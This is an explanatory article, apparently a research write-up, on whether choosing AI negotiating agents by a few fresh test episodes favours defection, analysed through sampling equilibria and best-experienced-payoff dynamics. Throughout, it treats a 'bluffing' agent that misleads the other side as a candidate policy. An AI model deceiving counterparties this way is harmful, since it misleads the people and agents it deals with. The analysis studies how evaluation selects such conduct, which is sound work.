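# Does selecting AI policies by a few fresh test episodes each favour defection? Sampling equilibrium as a model of evaluation-based selection

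## What does it mean to choose an AI policy by a few test episodes?

Developers often choose among several versions of an AI system by running each one on a few test cases and keeping the one with the best average score. When the system deals with other parties, as a negotiating agent does, each version's score depends partly on which parties it happens to meet.

Suppose a company sells used office furniture and wants an AI agent to bargain for it. It has two versions of the agent. The open version describes the goods honestly and looks for terms that suit both sides. The bluffing version misleads the other side and makes no concessions. The company sends each version into two negotiations with agents it meets in the market, scores each negotiation by what the company gained, and deploys the version with the higher average. The open version meets one open agent and one bluffer. The bluffing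 version meets two bluffers and gains little from either. The open version therefore averages higher and is deployed, although the bluffing version would have scored higher against either pair of opponents.

A policy is a rule that determines what an AI system does in each situation. A trained model is a policy, and so is a model with a particular set of written instructions (a prompt). A candidate is a policy that a developer is testing and may select. A test episode, or trial, is one scored run of a candidate, here against one opponent, the policy on the other side of the deal. Each candidate gets k test episodes, so k = 2 for the furniture company. Episodes are fresh when the developer makes a new, independent draw of opponents for each candidate, as the furniture company did. They are shared when every candidate faces the same opponents under the same conditions.

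Agents of this kind already exist. In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had its Claude agents buy and sell belongings for 69 employees. The agents closed 186 deals, and no person stepped in once the market had opened. Some employees asked for a friendly agent, and one told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a range of agents bargain over consumer goods and found that some got much better deals for their users than others, so a developer has good reason to compare candidates before deploying one.

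The comparison itself has a close real counterpart in a competition that Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues ran with 253 participants (*Advancing AI Negotiations*, 2025). Each participant wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Before submitting, they could write several versions in a practice environment and watch how the resulting agents did against each other. In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other, for about 120,000 negotiations in all. This round is close to shared episodes, since all the agents faced nearly the same opponents.

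### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest model of the furniture company's problem is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in early 1950. Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners who can each confess or stay silent. The encyclopedia also includes a version closer to trade. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each can hand over their cap or keep it. Each is better off keeping their cap whatever the other does, yet both would be happier if they swapped than if they both kept their caps.

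In the furniture market, dealing openly is cooperation and bluffing is defection. In the usual textbook payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The table gives the candidate's payoff in these points, with a second scale in brackets.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
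| Candidate cooperates | 3 (1) | 0 (−0.5) |
| Candidate defects | 5 (2) | 1 (0) |

Defection is the dominant action, meaning that it scores higher than cooperation whatever the opponent does. Against a cooperator, defecting scores 5 points and cooperating scores 3; against a defector, defecting scores 1 and cooperating scores 0. A candidate that defects therefore has the higher expected score in any market. If p is the share of cooperators among the policies in use, a cooperator averages 3p points per episode and a defector averages 1 + 4p. The defector's lead is 1 + p points, which a long enough run of tests would reveal.

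The second scale reduces the four payoffs to two numbers. Mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. A lone defector gets 1 + g, so g is the extra gain from defecting on a cooperator. A lone cooperator gets −l, so l is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both g and l are above zero. To convert any prisoner's dilemma to this scale, subtract the payoff for mutual defection from every entry, then divide by the difference between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. For the textbook payoffs that means subtracting 1 and dividing by 2:

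- 1 + g = (5 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 2, so g = 1
- −l = (0 − 1) / (3 − 1) = −0.5, so l = 0.5

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, use this conversion to compare laboratory experiments that paid their subjects on different scales. One of those experiments, with 114 subjects, had exactly g = 1 and l = 0.5. The scale could affect how people behave, but Dal Bó and Fréchette found no significant sign of this in the rounds they checked. If a developer keeps the candidate with the highest average, the scale cannot affect the choice, because the conversion changes every average in the same way and preserves their order.

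Real bargaining may not have these payoffs. In Project Deal, Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit from aggressive instructions. Agents with these instructions were no more likely to sell, and they got no better prices after adjusting for the higher asking prices of the people who had requested aggression. Vaccaro and colleagues found that, among negotiations that ended in a deal, agents with warm instructions claimed less value than others and agents with dominant instructions claimed more. But warm agents reached deals more often, and they did better overall in negotiations over several issues, where a good agreement can benefit both sides. In a market like that, openness may earn higher scores, so selecting for high scores would not threaten it. The prisoner's dilemma is the harder case because defection is better for the company that deploys it.

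### How a cooperator can win the test

If defection is dominant, the defecting candidate must win when both candidates are tested on the same episodes. When each candidate gets fresh episodes, the two meet different opponents, so a cooperator that draws cooperative opponents can outscore a defector that draws opponents who defect. A small table can list all the possible averages for k = 2.

| Cooperators met in two episodes | Cooperating candidate's average | Defecting candidate's average |
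|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1.5 | 3 |
| Two | 3 | 5 |

Within any row, the defector scores higher because defection is dominant. But each candidate is tested in fresh episodes, so the two can land in different rows. If the defecting candidate meets no cooperators, it averages 1 and loses to a cooperating candidate that meets one or two cooperators, which averages 1.5 or 3. If the cooperating candidate meets two cooperators and the defecting one meets one, they tie at 3. In every other case the defector wins.

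How often the lucky cases come up depends on what share of the policies in use cooperate. When half of them do, each candidate meets two cooperators in a quarter of tests, one in half of tests, and none in a quarter. The cooperator then wins outright in 3 tests out of 16, ties in 2, and loses to the defector in the other 11.

More episodes reduce the role of luck, but it can take many to get a reliable result. To plan their final round, Vaccaro and colleagues took 200 practice negotiations per agent and drew from the results at random to simulate the whole competition. They did this 1,000 times at each of several sample sizes, from 5 to 5,000 negotiations per agent. It typically took 100 to 200 negotiations per agent to reach their target of the same agent winning at least 95% of the simulations. Picking one winner from a large field is harder than telling two candidates apart, so we can't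 infer exactly how many episodes the furniture company needs, but the result suggests that two or three leave a lot to chance.

In Project Deal, a broken folding bike sold for $65 when a stronger Claude model represented the seller and for $38 when a weaker one did, with the same buyer and seller both times. The gap was $27, compared with an average of $3.64 across all the items that allowed such a comparison. Anthropic picked the bike as a striking example, but a developer with only one or two episodes per candidate can't tell whether the gap it sees is typical or unusually large, like the bike's.

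Scores also vary when there is no opponent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs each of six coding agents on the same set of tasks. An agent's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used. That variation comes from the agent's own behaviour, whereas in the furniture company's test it comes from the draw of opponents, which depends on what other developers have chosen.

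### Two meanings of "favours defection"

This way of choosing could favour defection in two senses. A single selection could pick the defector more often than not, or repeated selection by many developers could drive cooperators out of the market over time.

The answers can differ. Suppose one policy in ten in a market cooperates, and a developer gives each candidate two fresh episodes with the payoffs above. The cooperating candidate wins if it meets at least one cooperator (a 19% chance) and the defecting candidate meets none (an 81% chance). Both happen in about 15% of tests, so the single selection favours defection by more than five to one.

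Suppose that all developers choose their agents by this test, and that every month some of them replace their current agent, whether it cooperates or defects. Cooperators make up 10% of the outgoing agents and about 15% of the incoming ones, so their share of the market rises even though they lose most of the tests. Cooperators gain share whenever the fraction of tests they win exceeds their current share, so they need very few wins in a market full of defectors. In the market where half of the policies cooperate, their share would fall, because the cooperator would win only 5 tests in 16, or 31%, even if every tie went to it.

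With one episode each, the market with 10% cooperators also loses them. A cooperating candidate can win only if it meets a cooperator and the defecting candidate meets a defector, which has a 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% chance. The share of cooperators therefore falls, because they make up 9% of the policies coming in but 10% of those going out.

A company choosing one agent will care most about the first question, and anyone concerned with what sort of agents people will deal with in a few years will care more about the second. The second question also becomes more pressing as AI agents take over both sides of a transaction, which *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes in commercial bargaining. Each policy that a developer selects is then a possible opponent in the next developer's test.

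### Nash equilibrium and stability

Game theory's standard prediction for a market like this is a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player could do better by changing only its own action. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, where a player that switched to cooperation would go from 1 point to 0. If both players cooperate, either could go from 3 points to 5 by defecting, and if only one cooperates, that player could go from 0 to 1 by defecting.

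The usual argument for expecting a Nash equilibrium is that players form correct beliefs about what others will do and choose the best response. Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich (2021), in *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, point out that this is hard to justify when players know little about their situation. They borrow an example from Osborne and Rubinstein's *Games with Procedurally Rational Players* (1998), which introduced the sampling procedure to game theory. A newcomer to a town does not know which road to work is the least congested, so she tries each road several times and chooses the one that was best on average. She may try the best road on the day of a baseball game and find it congested. Once she settles on a road, she adds to the traffic that the next newcomer samples. A developer who tests negotiating agents is in much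 the same position, because the developer does not know the payoffs in advance or the share of cooperators in the market.

A sampling equilibrium is a mix of policies that reproduces itself when every developer chooses by this test. A market of only defectors is always a sampling equilibrium. Every opponent defects, so a cooperating candidate averages 0, a defecting candidate averages 1, and the developer picks the defector whatever k is.

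A mix can reproduce itself and still be fragile, because a small disturbance can drive the market away from it. A mix is locally stable if the market returns to it after any small disturbance. It is globally stable if the market reaches it from every starting mix that contains all the actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means that any market starting with some cooperators and some defectors would end up there.

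With the payoffs above, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium whether each candidate is tested on one fresh episode or two, but an all-defector market is stable only with one. Suppose a few developers deploy cooperators for reasons of their own, so that one policy in a hundred cooperates. With two episodes per candidate, the cooperating candidate wins about 2 tests in 100, so the share of cooperators begins to grow. With one episode per candidate, it wins slightly less than 1 in 100, so the share slowly shrinks back towards zero.

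## What is a sampling equilibrium?

A sampling equilibrium is a mix of policies in which each policy's share of the market equals the chance that a developer's test selects it. Osborne and Rubinstein devised the concept for people who know which actions they can take and little else. In one of their examples, a newcomer tries each road to work a few times and needs no view about how other drivers behave. In another, a bargainer must choose between a tough and a soft approach. She may have learned from experience that toughness wins, that softness does, or that it makes no difference. Other bargainers have drawn different conclusions from their own experiences, and how they act as a result determines what the next bargainer experiences.

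### One trial and k trials

Suppose first that a player tries each action once. The player draws an opponent at random from the population, uses the first action and records the payoff. The player then draws a new opponent for each of the other actions and adopts whichever action paid most. If several actions tie, each has an equal chance. Write α(a) for the share of the population that uses action a, and w(a, α) for the chance that the procedure ends with a. The mix α is an S(1) equilibrium if

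w(a, α) = α(a) for every action a.

An S(k) equilibrium meets the same condition, except that the player tries each action k times, against a new opponent each time, and compares the total payoffs. Comparing averages would give the same result, because every action gets k trials. With two actions, cooperate and defect, one number p describes the mix, and the condition becomes w(p) = p.

With one trial, only the ranking of the payoffs matters, so raising the lone defector's payoff from 5 points to 500 would not change any comparison in the prisoner's dilemma. With two trials, the sizes of the payoffs matter too. A cooperating candidate that meets two cooperators averages 3 points, the same as a defecting candidate that meets one cooperator and one defector. With the higher payoff, the defecting candidate would average 250.5 points and win.

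Sampling equilibria, unlike Nash equilibria, can also depend on how much better it is to meet one kind of opponent than another. Suppose that anyone who meets a cooperator gets an extra 10 points, whatever they do themselves. Nash equilibrium compares the two actions against the same opponent, so the 10 points cancel out. They don't always cancel in the two-trial test, because the two candidates can meet different opponents. A cooperating candidate that meets two cooperators now averages 13 and a defecting candidate that meets only one averages 8, so the cooperator wins instead of tying.

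Every symmetric game has at least one S(k) equilibrium for each k. With two actions, this follows from the graph of w(p) against p. The chance w(p) is a polynomial in p, so the graph has no jumps. It starts at or above 0 when p = 0 and ends at or below 1 when p = 1, so it must meet the line w(p) = p somewhere. For games with more actions, Osborne and Rubinstein use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. The function that takes the current mix and returns the mix the tests would select is continuous, so by the theorem it must return at least one mix unchanged.

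In the prisoner's dilemma the theorem adds little, since a market of defectors is always an equilibrium. It is more useful in games where no single action can take over the population, such as Osborne and Rubinstein's first example. That game has two actions, a and b, which can represent choosing between two roads, each better empty than shared.

| | Opponent takes a | Opponent takes b |
|---|---|---|
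| Player takes a | 2 | 4 |
| Player takes b | 3 | 1 |

Let p be the share of drivers who take road a, and let newcomers try each road once. Road a can win the test in two ways:

- The opponent in the trial of a takes b, which has chance 1 − p. Road a then pays 4, more than b can ever pay.
- The opponent in the trial of a takes a, and the opponent in the trial of b takes b, which has chance p(1 − p). Road a then pays 2 and road b pays 1.

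Adding the two gives w(p) = 1 − p². Setting this equal to p gives p² + p − 1 = 0, and the positive solution is p = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. In the game's symmetric Nash equilibrium, the two roads have the same expected payoff, so 4 − 2p = 1 + 2p and 75% of drivers take road a. With 62% of drivers on road a, the expected payoff is about 2.8 on road a and 2.2 on road b. Road a's share still does not rise, because 38% of newcomers happen to get a worse result when they try a than when they try b.

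### How the mix changes over time

Osborne and Rubinstein's model is static. Sethi (2000), in *Stability of Equilibria in Games with Procedurally Rational Players*, added an account of how the population moves. Divide time into short periods of length h. In each period a fraction 1 − e^(−λh) of the players leave, where λ is the rate of leaving, and an equal number of newcomers arrive and choose by testing. The share of cooperators is then

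p(t + h) = e^(−λh) p(t) + (1 − e^(−λh)) w(p(t)).

The first term counts the cooperators who stay and the second counts those who arrive. Now subtract p(t) from both sides, divide by h and let h shrink towards zero. The fraction (1 − e^(−λh))/h tends to λ, so p changes at the rate λ(w(p) − p). Choosing the unit of time so that λ = 1 gives

rate of change of p = w(p) − p.

In the market where 10% of policies cooperate, a developer who tests each candidate on two fresh episodes and breaks ties with a coin flip picks a cooperator about 15.5% of the time. If developers replace a fifth of their agents this way each month, the share of cooperators next month is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 15.5%, or 11.1%.

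The formula assumes that a player's chance of leaving does not depend on its action, as Arigapudi and colleagues state. If developers withdrew bluffing agents sooner than open ones, perhaps after complaints, cooperators would do better than the formula predicts. The formula also assumes a population large enough for the luck of individual tests to average out.

Later papers call this process the best-experienced-payoff dynamics. Its rest points, where p stops changing, are exactly the sampling equilibria. In the road example, w(p) − p is positive when p is below 0.62 and negative when p is above it, so the share on road a moves towards 0.62 from any starting point. By contrast, Osborne and Rubinstein give a game in which w(p) = p for every p, so the population stays wherever it starts.

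Under sampling, an action with a lower average payoff than the alternative can still gain share. Most models of evolution in games assume that the action with the higher average payoff gains share. In the market with 10% cooperators, the cooperators' share grows even though a cooperator averages 0.3 points per episode and a defector averages 1.4.

The parts of the model correspond to AI selection as follows.

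| Game theory | Selection of AI policies |
|---|---|
| Action | A policy, such as the open or the bluffing version of the furniture agent |
| Trial | One test episode against a newly drawn opponent |
| Population | All the policies in use in the market |
| Revision | A developer tests the candidates and deploys the winner in place of its current policy |
| Rest point | A mix in which newly selected policies have the same shares as the policies they replace |

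### Which candidates to test and how to break ties

Sandholm, Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2019), in *Stability for Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics*, study a family of procedures, each defined by a rule for which actions to test, a number of trials and a rule for breaking ties. S(k) equilibria are the rest points when players test every action k times and break ties at random. Under the "test-two" rule, a player tests only the current action and one other, drawn at random. Under the "stick-if-tie" rule, a player keeps the current action whenever it is among the best. A developer that compares its deployed agent with one new version at a time, and switches only if the new one scores higher, follows both rules.

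With only one cooperating and one defecting candidate, testing two actions tests them all, so only the handling of ties can make a difference. If half of the policies in the market cooperate and each candidate gets two episodes with the textbook payoffs, the developer selects the cooperator in 19% of tests when ties go to the defector, 25% when a coin decides, and 31% when ties go to the cooperator.

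With three actions, the stable outcome can depend on which actions are tested and how many times. Sandholm and colleagues give an example in which competing sellers choose among three prices, and everyone charging the lowest price is a Nash equilibrium. If sellers try all three prices once each, that outcome is also the only rest point. If they try two of the prices once each, or all three twice each, it becomes unstable and a mix of prices is stable instead.

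Partial testing can even preserve an action that could never beat the best one. In another of their examples, action 1 always pays 1 and action 2 always pays 2, so action 1 loses to action 2 whenever a player tests both. Action 3 pays 2, except against another player using action 3, when it pays 0. If players use test-two with one trial each and break ties at random, about 5% of the population uses action 1 at the only rest point. Action 1 survives because some players compare it only with action 3, and action 3 happens to pay 0 in that test. If everyone tested all three actions, action 1 would disappear. A poor AI policy could persist in the same way if developers often left the best alternative out of the comparison.

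### Why the dominated action never has the better odds

In the furniture company's test, the open version met one open agent and one bluffer and averaged 1.5 points, while the bluffing version met two bluffers and averaged 1. If they had met each other's opponents instead, the open version would have averaged 0 and the bluffing version 3. That outcome was equally likely, because both versions draw their opponents from the same market.

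The same swap works for any test that the cooperator wins. Call the cooperating candidate's opponents X and the defecting candidate's opponents Y, with k opponents in each group, and suppose that the cooperator wins or ties. Three comparisons then hold:

- Defecting against X scores more than cooperating against X, because defection is dominant.
- Cooperating against X scores at least as much as defecting against Y, because the cooperator won or tied.
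- Defecting against Y scores more than cooperating against Y, again because defection is dominant.

Suppose the cooperator faces opponents X, the defector faces opponents Y, and the cooperator wins or ties. Defecting scores more than cooperating against the same opponents, so defecting against X scores more than cooperating against Y. The defector would therefore win outright if the two candidates swapped opponents. Every test that the cooperator wins or ties thus has an equally likely counterpart that the defector wins, and no two tests share a counterpart. The cooperator's chance of selection therefore cannot exceed the defector's, whatever the share of cooperators in the market, the number of episodes or the rule for ties.

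The cooperator's chance is always below one half, because the defector also wins whenever both candidates meet the same number of cooperators. When half of the policies in the market cooperate, the cooperator wins or ties in 5 tests out of 16. The defector wins the 5 tests in which the two candidates' numbers of cooperators are swapped, and the remaining 6, in which those numbers are equal.

Osborne and Rubinstein use this argument for games with any number of actions, swapping the samples of two actions and leaving the rest unchanged. They apply it to a game in which two people each own two books. Each person values each of their own books at 1 and each of the other person's at 3, and decides how many to give the other with no promise of anything in return. Keeping both books dominates giving one, and giving one dominates giving both. In one S(1) equilibrium, about 52% of people keep both,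 28% give one and 20% give both. People use the dominated actions, but each less often than the actions that dominate it. Sandholm and colleagues extend the result to rest points under test-two and similar rules.

With fresh episodes and one candidate of each kind, a single selection is therefore always more likely to pick the defector, so selection favours defection in the first sense. It also does so in the second sense if cooperators make up half of the market or more, because they win less than half of the tests and their share must fall. Below one half, their share can still grow, as it does in the market that starts with 10% cooperators.

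The argument holds only if both candidates have the same number of episodes. Suppose each player scores 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, a lone defector scores 1.2, and 70% of policies in the market cooperate. A developer has used a defecting agent for years and knows it averages about 0.84. The developer then tries a cooperating agent once. The new agent has a 70% chance of meeting a cooperator and scoring 1, so the developer adopts it in 70% of such tests.

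Danenberg and Spiegler argue in *Representative Sampling Equilibrium* (2022) that sampling every action equally often fits deliberate experiments, but that people who learn by watching others see popular actions more often. Someone choosing a phone by asking friends will hear most about the best-selling brand. Danenberg and Spiegler therefore make the number of observations of each action proportional to how often people choose it. Their choosers, like Osborne and Rubinstein's, take each action's average payoff at face value, even when it is based on few observations.

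### Sampling what opponents do

A developer who knew the payoffs could instead use a small sample to learn how others act. In Osborne and Rubinstein's (2003) *Sampling Equilibrium, with an Application to Strategic Voting*, each player observes the actions of a few others, treats them as an accurate picture of the population and chooses the best response. In their application, voters learn how two or three other people intend to vote, then decide whether to back their favourite or a compromise candidate. This procedure is usually called action sampling, and the 1998 procedure is called payoff sampling. However, the names are not used consistently. The 2003 paper also calls its concept "sampling equilibrium", and Oyama, Sandholm and Tercieux (2015), in *Sampling best response dynamics and deterministic equilibrium selection*, use "action sampling" for Sethi's model.

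Under action sampling, developers who know the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma never choose cooperation. Suppose a developer observes k opponents, j of whom cooperate, and takes j/k as the share of cooperators in the market. With the textbook payoffs, the developer then expects a defecting agent to average 1 + j/k points more than a cooperating one. This difference is positive for every possible j, so the developer always selects a defector, and the share of cooperators falls at the rate p until none are left. Oyama and colleagues note that action sampling eliminates strictly dominated actions in general, because players switch only to actions that are optimal against some mix of opponents.

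Cooperation can survive under payoff sampling but not under action sampling. Both procedures use small samples, so the difference comes from how they assign opponents. Payoff sampling tests each action against its own set of opponents, so a cooperator can win, but only by drawing a better set. Action sampling tests both actions against the same set, and defection does better against any set.

The two procedures can also give different results when neither action is dominated. In the road example, a newcomer who observes one driver takes the other road, so w(p) = 1 − p and half of the drivers end up on road a, compared with 62% under payoff sampling. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021), in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games*, compare the procedures in a game where buyers and sellers of houses either insist on a better price or give way, and talks are likely to fail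 if both insist. When all newcomers use samples of the same size, the market almost always settles into a state where one side insists and the other gives way if they sample the actions of two or more opponents. If they sample payoffs instead, small samples can sustain a stable mix of insisting and giving way on both sides, and talks often fail.

More careful statistics would not restore cooperation under action sampling. Salant and Cherry (2020), in *Statistical Inference in Games*, let players use statistical inference to estimate others' actions from the sample, but in the prisoner's dilemma defection is the best response to every estimate. Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, adds random errors to players' responses. Every action then keeps some share of the population, so a few players would still cooperate by mistake.

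The procedure that fits a developer depends on what the developer knows. Arigapudi and colleagues consider action sampling plausible for players who know the payoffs and can reason strategically but do not know how common each action is. The furniture company sees only what each negotiation earned. To use action sampling, it would have to work out whether each opponent was open or bluffing, and what the other version of its agent would have earned against the same opponent. With that information, it would deploy the bluffing version every time.

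## Why does one trial of each policy lead to defection, and when does it not?

With one test episode per candidate, a cooperating candidate scores 1 if it meets a cooperator and −l if it meets a defector. A defecting candidate scores 1 + g if it meets a cooperator and 0 if it meets a defector. The cooperating candidate therefore scores higher only when it meets a cooperator and the defecting candidate meets a defector.

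If a share p of the policies in the market cooperate, the cooperating candidate meets a cooperator with chance p, and the defecting candidate meets a defector with chance 1 − p. The two draws are independent, so

w(p) = p(1 − p).

The two candidates can never tie, so the rule for ties does not matter. Subtracting p gives

rate of change of p = p(1 − p) − p = −p².

This is negative whenever the market contains any cooperators, so their share falls towards zero from every starting mix. Sethi worked this out for one set of payoffs, and Arigapudi and colleagues give the version with g and l. Neither g nor l appears in the result, because only the order of the payoffs matters when each policy is tried once.

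The cooperating candidate wins with probability w(p) = p − p². If it won whenever it met a cooperator, it would win with probability p and the share of cooperators would stay constant. The share falls because, with probability p², both candidates meet cooperators and the defecting candidate wins.

Osborne and Rubinstein prove a more general result for any two-player game with two actions, one of them dominant. The dominated action can win only when the two candidates meet opponents who play different actions. This can happen in two ways, and the dominated action can win in at most one of them. If p is now the dominated action's share, its chance of selection is therefore at most p(1 − p), which is less than p, so it disappears. In a market where open dealing was the dominant action, testing each candidate once would remove the bluffers in the same way.

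The product p(1 − p) is at most one quarter, which it reaches when p is one half. A developer who tests each candidate once therefore picks the defector with probability at least three quarters, whatever the mix of policies in the market.

### A slow decline

The cooperators disappear slowly, because the chance that both candidates meet cooperators shrinks with the square of p. If p changes at the rate −p², then 1/p rises by exactly 1 per unit of time. Starting from a share p₀, the share at time t is

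p(t) = p₀ / (1 + p₀t).

One unit of time is a round of replacement, in which developers make as many replacements as there are policies in the market. If p is the cooperating share, 1/p rises by 1 each round. A fall from 50% to 5% raises 1/p from 2 to 20, so it takes 18 rounds. Falling from 5% to 1% takes another 80. If developers replaced a fifth of their agents each month, the fall from 50% to 5% would take about seven and a half years.

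Under action sampling, the share of cooperators falls at the rate p, so the same drop takes only 2.3 rounds. Both procedures end in universal defection, but a visible minority of cooperators could remain for years in a market that tests each candidate once.

A small inflow of cooperators can also sustain that minority. Suppose that one replacement in a hundred goes to a cooperator for reasons unrelated to the test, perhaps because a few companies insist on honest agents. The cooperators' share p then settles at about 10%, where 0.99p(1 − p) + 0.01 = p. Under action sampling, the same inflow would sustain only 1%.

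Cooperation still disappears when the buyers' agents are separated from the sellers' agents. Let p be the share of cooperators among buying agents and q the share among selling agents. A buyer's candidates meet only sellers, so p changes at the rate q(1 − q) − p. Similarly, q changes at the rate p(1 − p) − q. The sum p + q therefore falls at the rate p² + q² until no cooperators remain on either side.

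### Adding a second opponent

The result changes if each episode has two opponents instead of one. Suppose three furniture companies share a warehouse, and each company's agent decides whether to help pay for the warehouse's upkeep. The payoffs in Sethi's three-player prisoner's dilemma fit this case.

| | Both opponents defect | One opponent cooperates | Both opponents cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
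| Candidate cooperates | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Candidate defects | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Each cooperating opponent adds 2 points to the candidate's score, and cooperating lowers the candidate's score by 1, so defection is dominant. Sethi's two-player example has the same structure with one opponent, so a cooperator scores 0 or 2 and a defector scores 1 or 3. In that game, selection based on one trial of each policy eliminates cooperation.

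With two opponents, the cooperating candidate wins whenever it meets more cooperators than the defecting candidate does. That can happen in two ways:

- It meets one cooperator and the defecting candidate meets none, which has chance 2p(1 − p) × (1 − p)².
- It meets two cooperators and the defecting candidate meets at most one, which has chance p² × (1 − p²).

When 10% of the policies in the market cooperate, the two chances add up to about 15.6%, so the share of cooperators grows. When each episode has only one opponent, the figure is 9%, and the share shrinks.

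Setting the sum equal to p and dividing by p gives 3p³ − 6p² + 5p − 1 = 0, whose only real solution is about 0.28. Sethi shows that the share of cooperators rises when it is below this level and falls when it is above. Every market that starts with some cooperators therefore ends up with about 28% cooperators, and universal defection is unstable.

Defectors still score 1 point more than cooperators on average, whatever the mix. The average score across the market is about 1.85 points, compared with 1 point under universal defection. A developer who tests two candidates in this market picks the defector 72% of the time, but the share of defectors doesn't grow because 72% of the policies being replaced are also defectors.

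### Adding a third action

A third action can have the same effect with only one opponent per episode. In Osborne and Rubinstein's book exchange, keeping both books is the dominant action, but Sethi shows that the equilibrium where everyone keeps both is unstable. The mix in which about 48% of people give away one or both books is stable.

Suppose nearly everyone keeps both their books, and a newcomer tries each action once. Keeping both almost always yields 2, the value of the newcomer's own books. Against someone who gives one book, giving one yields 4 and giving both yields 3. Either beats 2, so a chance meeting with a giver in either of those two trials can turn the newcomer into a giver.

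When 98% of people keep both books, 1% give one and 1% give both, about 3.9% of newcomers become givers, nearly twice the current 2%. In Sethi's simulation from this starting point, the population moved quickly to the stable mix. He proved that the population returns to this mix after a small disturbance, and his simulations suggest that it also gets there from every other starting point except one where everyone keeps both books.

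The furniture company could run an equivalent test by comparing a bluffing agent with one that makes small concessions and one that makes large ones. A market of bluffers would be unstable if either conceding agent, when the other side made a small concession, earned more than a bluffer earns against another bluffer. Adding a second copy of the same open agent is a different change, because the copies would behave identically.

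A third action does not always prevent defection. In the three-price game that Sandholm and colleagues discuss, the lowest price takes over if sellers try every price once. When a seller meets a rival charging the middle price, only the middle of the two higher prices can improve on the low-price outcome, because the high price earns nothing.

### Counting chances near universal defection

These cases depend on how many ways one rare cooperator can change a test's result. Izquierdo and Izquierdo (2022), in *Stability of strict equilibria in best experienced payoff dynamics*, explain why it is enough to consider one cooperator at a time. If a small share ε of the population departs from the equilibrium, the chance of drawing two such policies in the same test is of order ε², which is negligible compared with ε.

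In the three-player dilemma, a developer draws two opponents for each candidate, four in all. If 1% of policies cooperate, about 96.1% of tests include no cooperating opponent, 3.9% include one, and fewer than 0.1% include more. A lone cooperating opponent is equally likely to face either candidate. The cooperating candidate therefore meets it and wins in about 1.9% of tests, almost double the cooperators' share of the market.

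More generally, we can multiply the number of opponents in a trial by the number of alternative actions that would win after meeting a single policy that departs from the equilibrium. If the product is above 1, the alternatives win more often than their current share, so the equilibrium is unstable.

| Game, with one trial of each action | Opponents per trial | Alternatives that can win | Product |
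|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three-player prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Book exchange | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The two-player dilemma is exactly on the boundary. Near universal defection, cooperators win almost as often as they need to in order to keep their share, falling short only by the small term p², so they decline slowly. Testing each policy more than once also raises the product, provided that meeting one cooperator is still enough to win.

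Sethi states the argument as two theorems about strict equilibria, in which each player would lose by switching alone. He calls an equilibrium *inferior* if, whenever one other player departs from it, a player has an alternative action that gives a higher payoff than the equilibrium did. He calls it *twice inferior* if the player has at least two such alternatives. With one trial of each action, every inferior equilibrium is unstable in games with three or more players, and every twice inferior equilibrium is unstable in two-player games.

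Mutual defection in the two-player dilemma is inferior, because two cooperators each do better than two defectors. It cannot be twice inferior, because cooperation is the only alternative. Sethi notes that a dominant action can be unstable under this test only if the number of players and the number of actions add up to at least five. The ordinary prisoner's dilemma has two of each, so defection cannot be unstable under this test.

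Arigapudi and colleagues later found a condition that is necessary and sufficient for stability, except when total payoffs happen to tie or when there are two players with one trial each. In the latter case, the condition is still sufficient but not necessary, since mutual defection is stable without meeting it.

### When one cooperating opponent is not enough

A second opponent helps cooperation only if a single cooperator can raise the candidate's score enough. In Sethi's public goods game, for example, each player can contribute to a common pool, and every unit contributed returns β units to each player, including the contributor. Not contributing is dominant if β is below 1. Sethi's condition for instability is that 2β exceeds 1, so that two contributors each get back more than they put in.

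Suppose three players each contribute either one unit or nothing. With one trial of each policy, the stable share of contributors depends on β as follows.

| Return to each player per unit contributed | Dominant action | Stable share of contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Between 1/3 and 1/2 | Not contributing | 0% |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Not contributing | About 28% |
| Above 1 | Contributing | About 72% |

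In the first row, all three players would be better off if everyone contributed, but a contributing candidate wins only if it meets two contributors and the other candidate meets none. This happens with probability p²(1 − p)², which is far below the contributors' current share p, so they fall from 50% to 5% of the market in under three rounds of replacement. In the second row, the share of contributors is higher in larger groups, at about 33% with three opponents per episode and 37% with five.

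In the third row, the same luck reduces cooperation. A contributor who meets one free rider can score less than a free rider who meets only contributors, even though contributing is the dominant action. Sandholm and colleagues call a policy like free riding a spoiler, because it gains by lowering the score of the policy everyone else uses. With one trial of each policy and three or more players, universal contribution is unstable, and in the three-player game about 28% of the market ends up free riding.

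This contrast is the main result of *Efficiency and stability of sampling equilibrium in public goods games* (Mantilla, Sethi and Cárdenas, 2020). The standard prediction jumps from no contributions to full contributions when the return becomes high enough to make contributing dominant, but the stable sampling equilibrium is a mix of both actions below and above that threshold. So with three or more players, when each action is tried once, fewer players choose the dominant action than the standard prediction implies, whether or not that action is good for the group.

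Mantilla and colleagues find that cooperation fares better when there are two players and at least three possible levels of contribution. In that case, universal free riding is unstable when contributing would be better for the group, and universal contribution is stable when it is both the dominant strategy and best for the group.

### Tests with several AI agents in one episode

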